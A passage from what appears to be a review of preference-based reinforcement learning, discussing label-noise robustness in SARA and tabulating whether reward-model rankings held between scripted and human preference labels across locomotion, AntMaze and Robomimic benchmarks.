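Random flips shrink the difference between the two groups without changing its direction. But if annotators consistently mistake a fast shuffle for a steady walk, the shuffles end up in the preferred group and SARA will reward them. The experiment shows that SARA handles random errors well, but it doesn't test errors that annotators share. It also doesn't show whether SARA's ranking would change between scripted and human labels, because it used only human labels, with and without flips.

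### Rankings and scores side by side

Most of these methods have been tested on only two sources of human labels, the expert labels from Kim and colleagues and the crowd labels from Yuan and colleagues. Testing with new annotators is a better check. Muslimani and Taylor did this in a small study, where their method beat PEBBLE with both kinds of label.

The table lists the comparisons relevant to whether a ranking held. Each change in score is the average with human labels minus the average with scripted labels. Where a model has two numbers, the first comes from Yuan and colleagues and the second from Pang and colleagues.

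| Comparison | Source of human labels | Did the ranking hold? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and Markovian rewards, IQL, locomotion | Kim and colleagues | No: a near tie became a 21-point lead for the transformer | Transformer +4, Markovian −17 |
| Transformer and LSTM rewards, IQL, locomotion | Kim and colleagues | No, though the LSTM's scripted lead may be chance | Transformer +4, LSTM −15 |
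| The same three rewards, AntMaze | Kim and colleagues | Yes | Transformer −1, LSTM −15, Markovian −6 |
| The same three rewards, Robomimic | Kim and colleagues | Yes, but the transformer and Markovian rewards are nearly level | All −3 to −5 |
| Transformer and Markovian rewards, TD3+BC, locomotion | Crowd workers | No: the transformer moved ahead in both studies | Transformer +8 and −10, Markovian −23 and −27 |
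| Transformer and Markovian rewards, CQL, locomotion | Crowd workers | Yes, in both studies | All less than 4 points |
| Transformer and Markovian rewards, IQL, locomotion | Crowd workers | Yes in the first study, no in the rerun | Transformer −1 and +14, Markovian about −1 in both |
| DPPO and transformer reward with IQL | An and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | Yes | Similar with both kinds of label |
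| OPPO and its rivals | Kim and colleagues | Unknown, because the rivals differ | OPPO +2, with far fewer human labels |
| Muslimani and Taylor's method and PEBBLE | 16 participants | Yes | About equal for the new method on the cart task |
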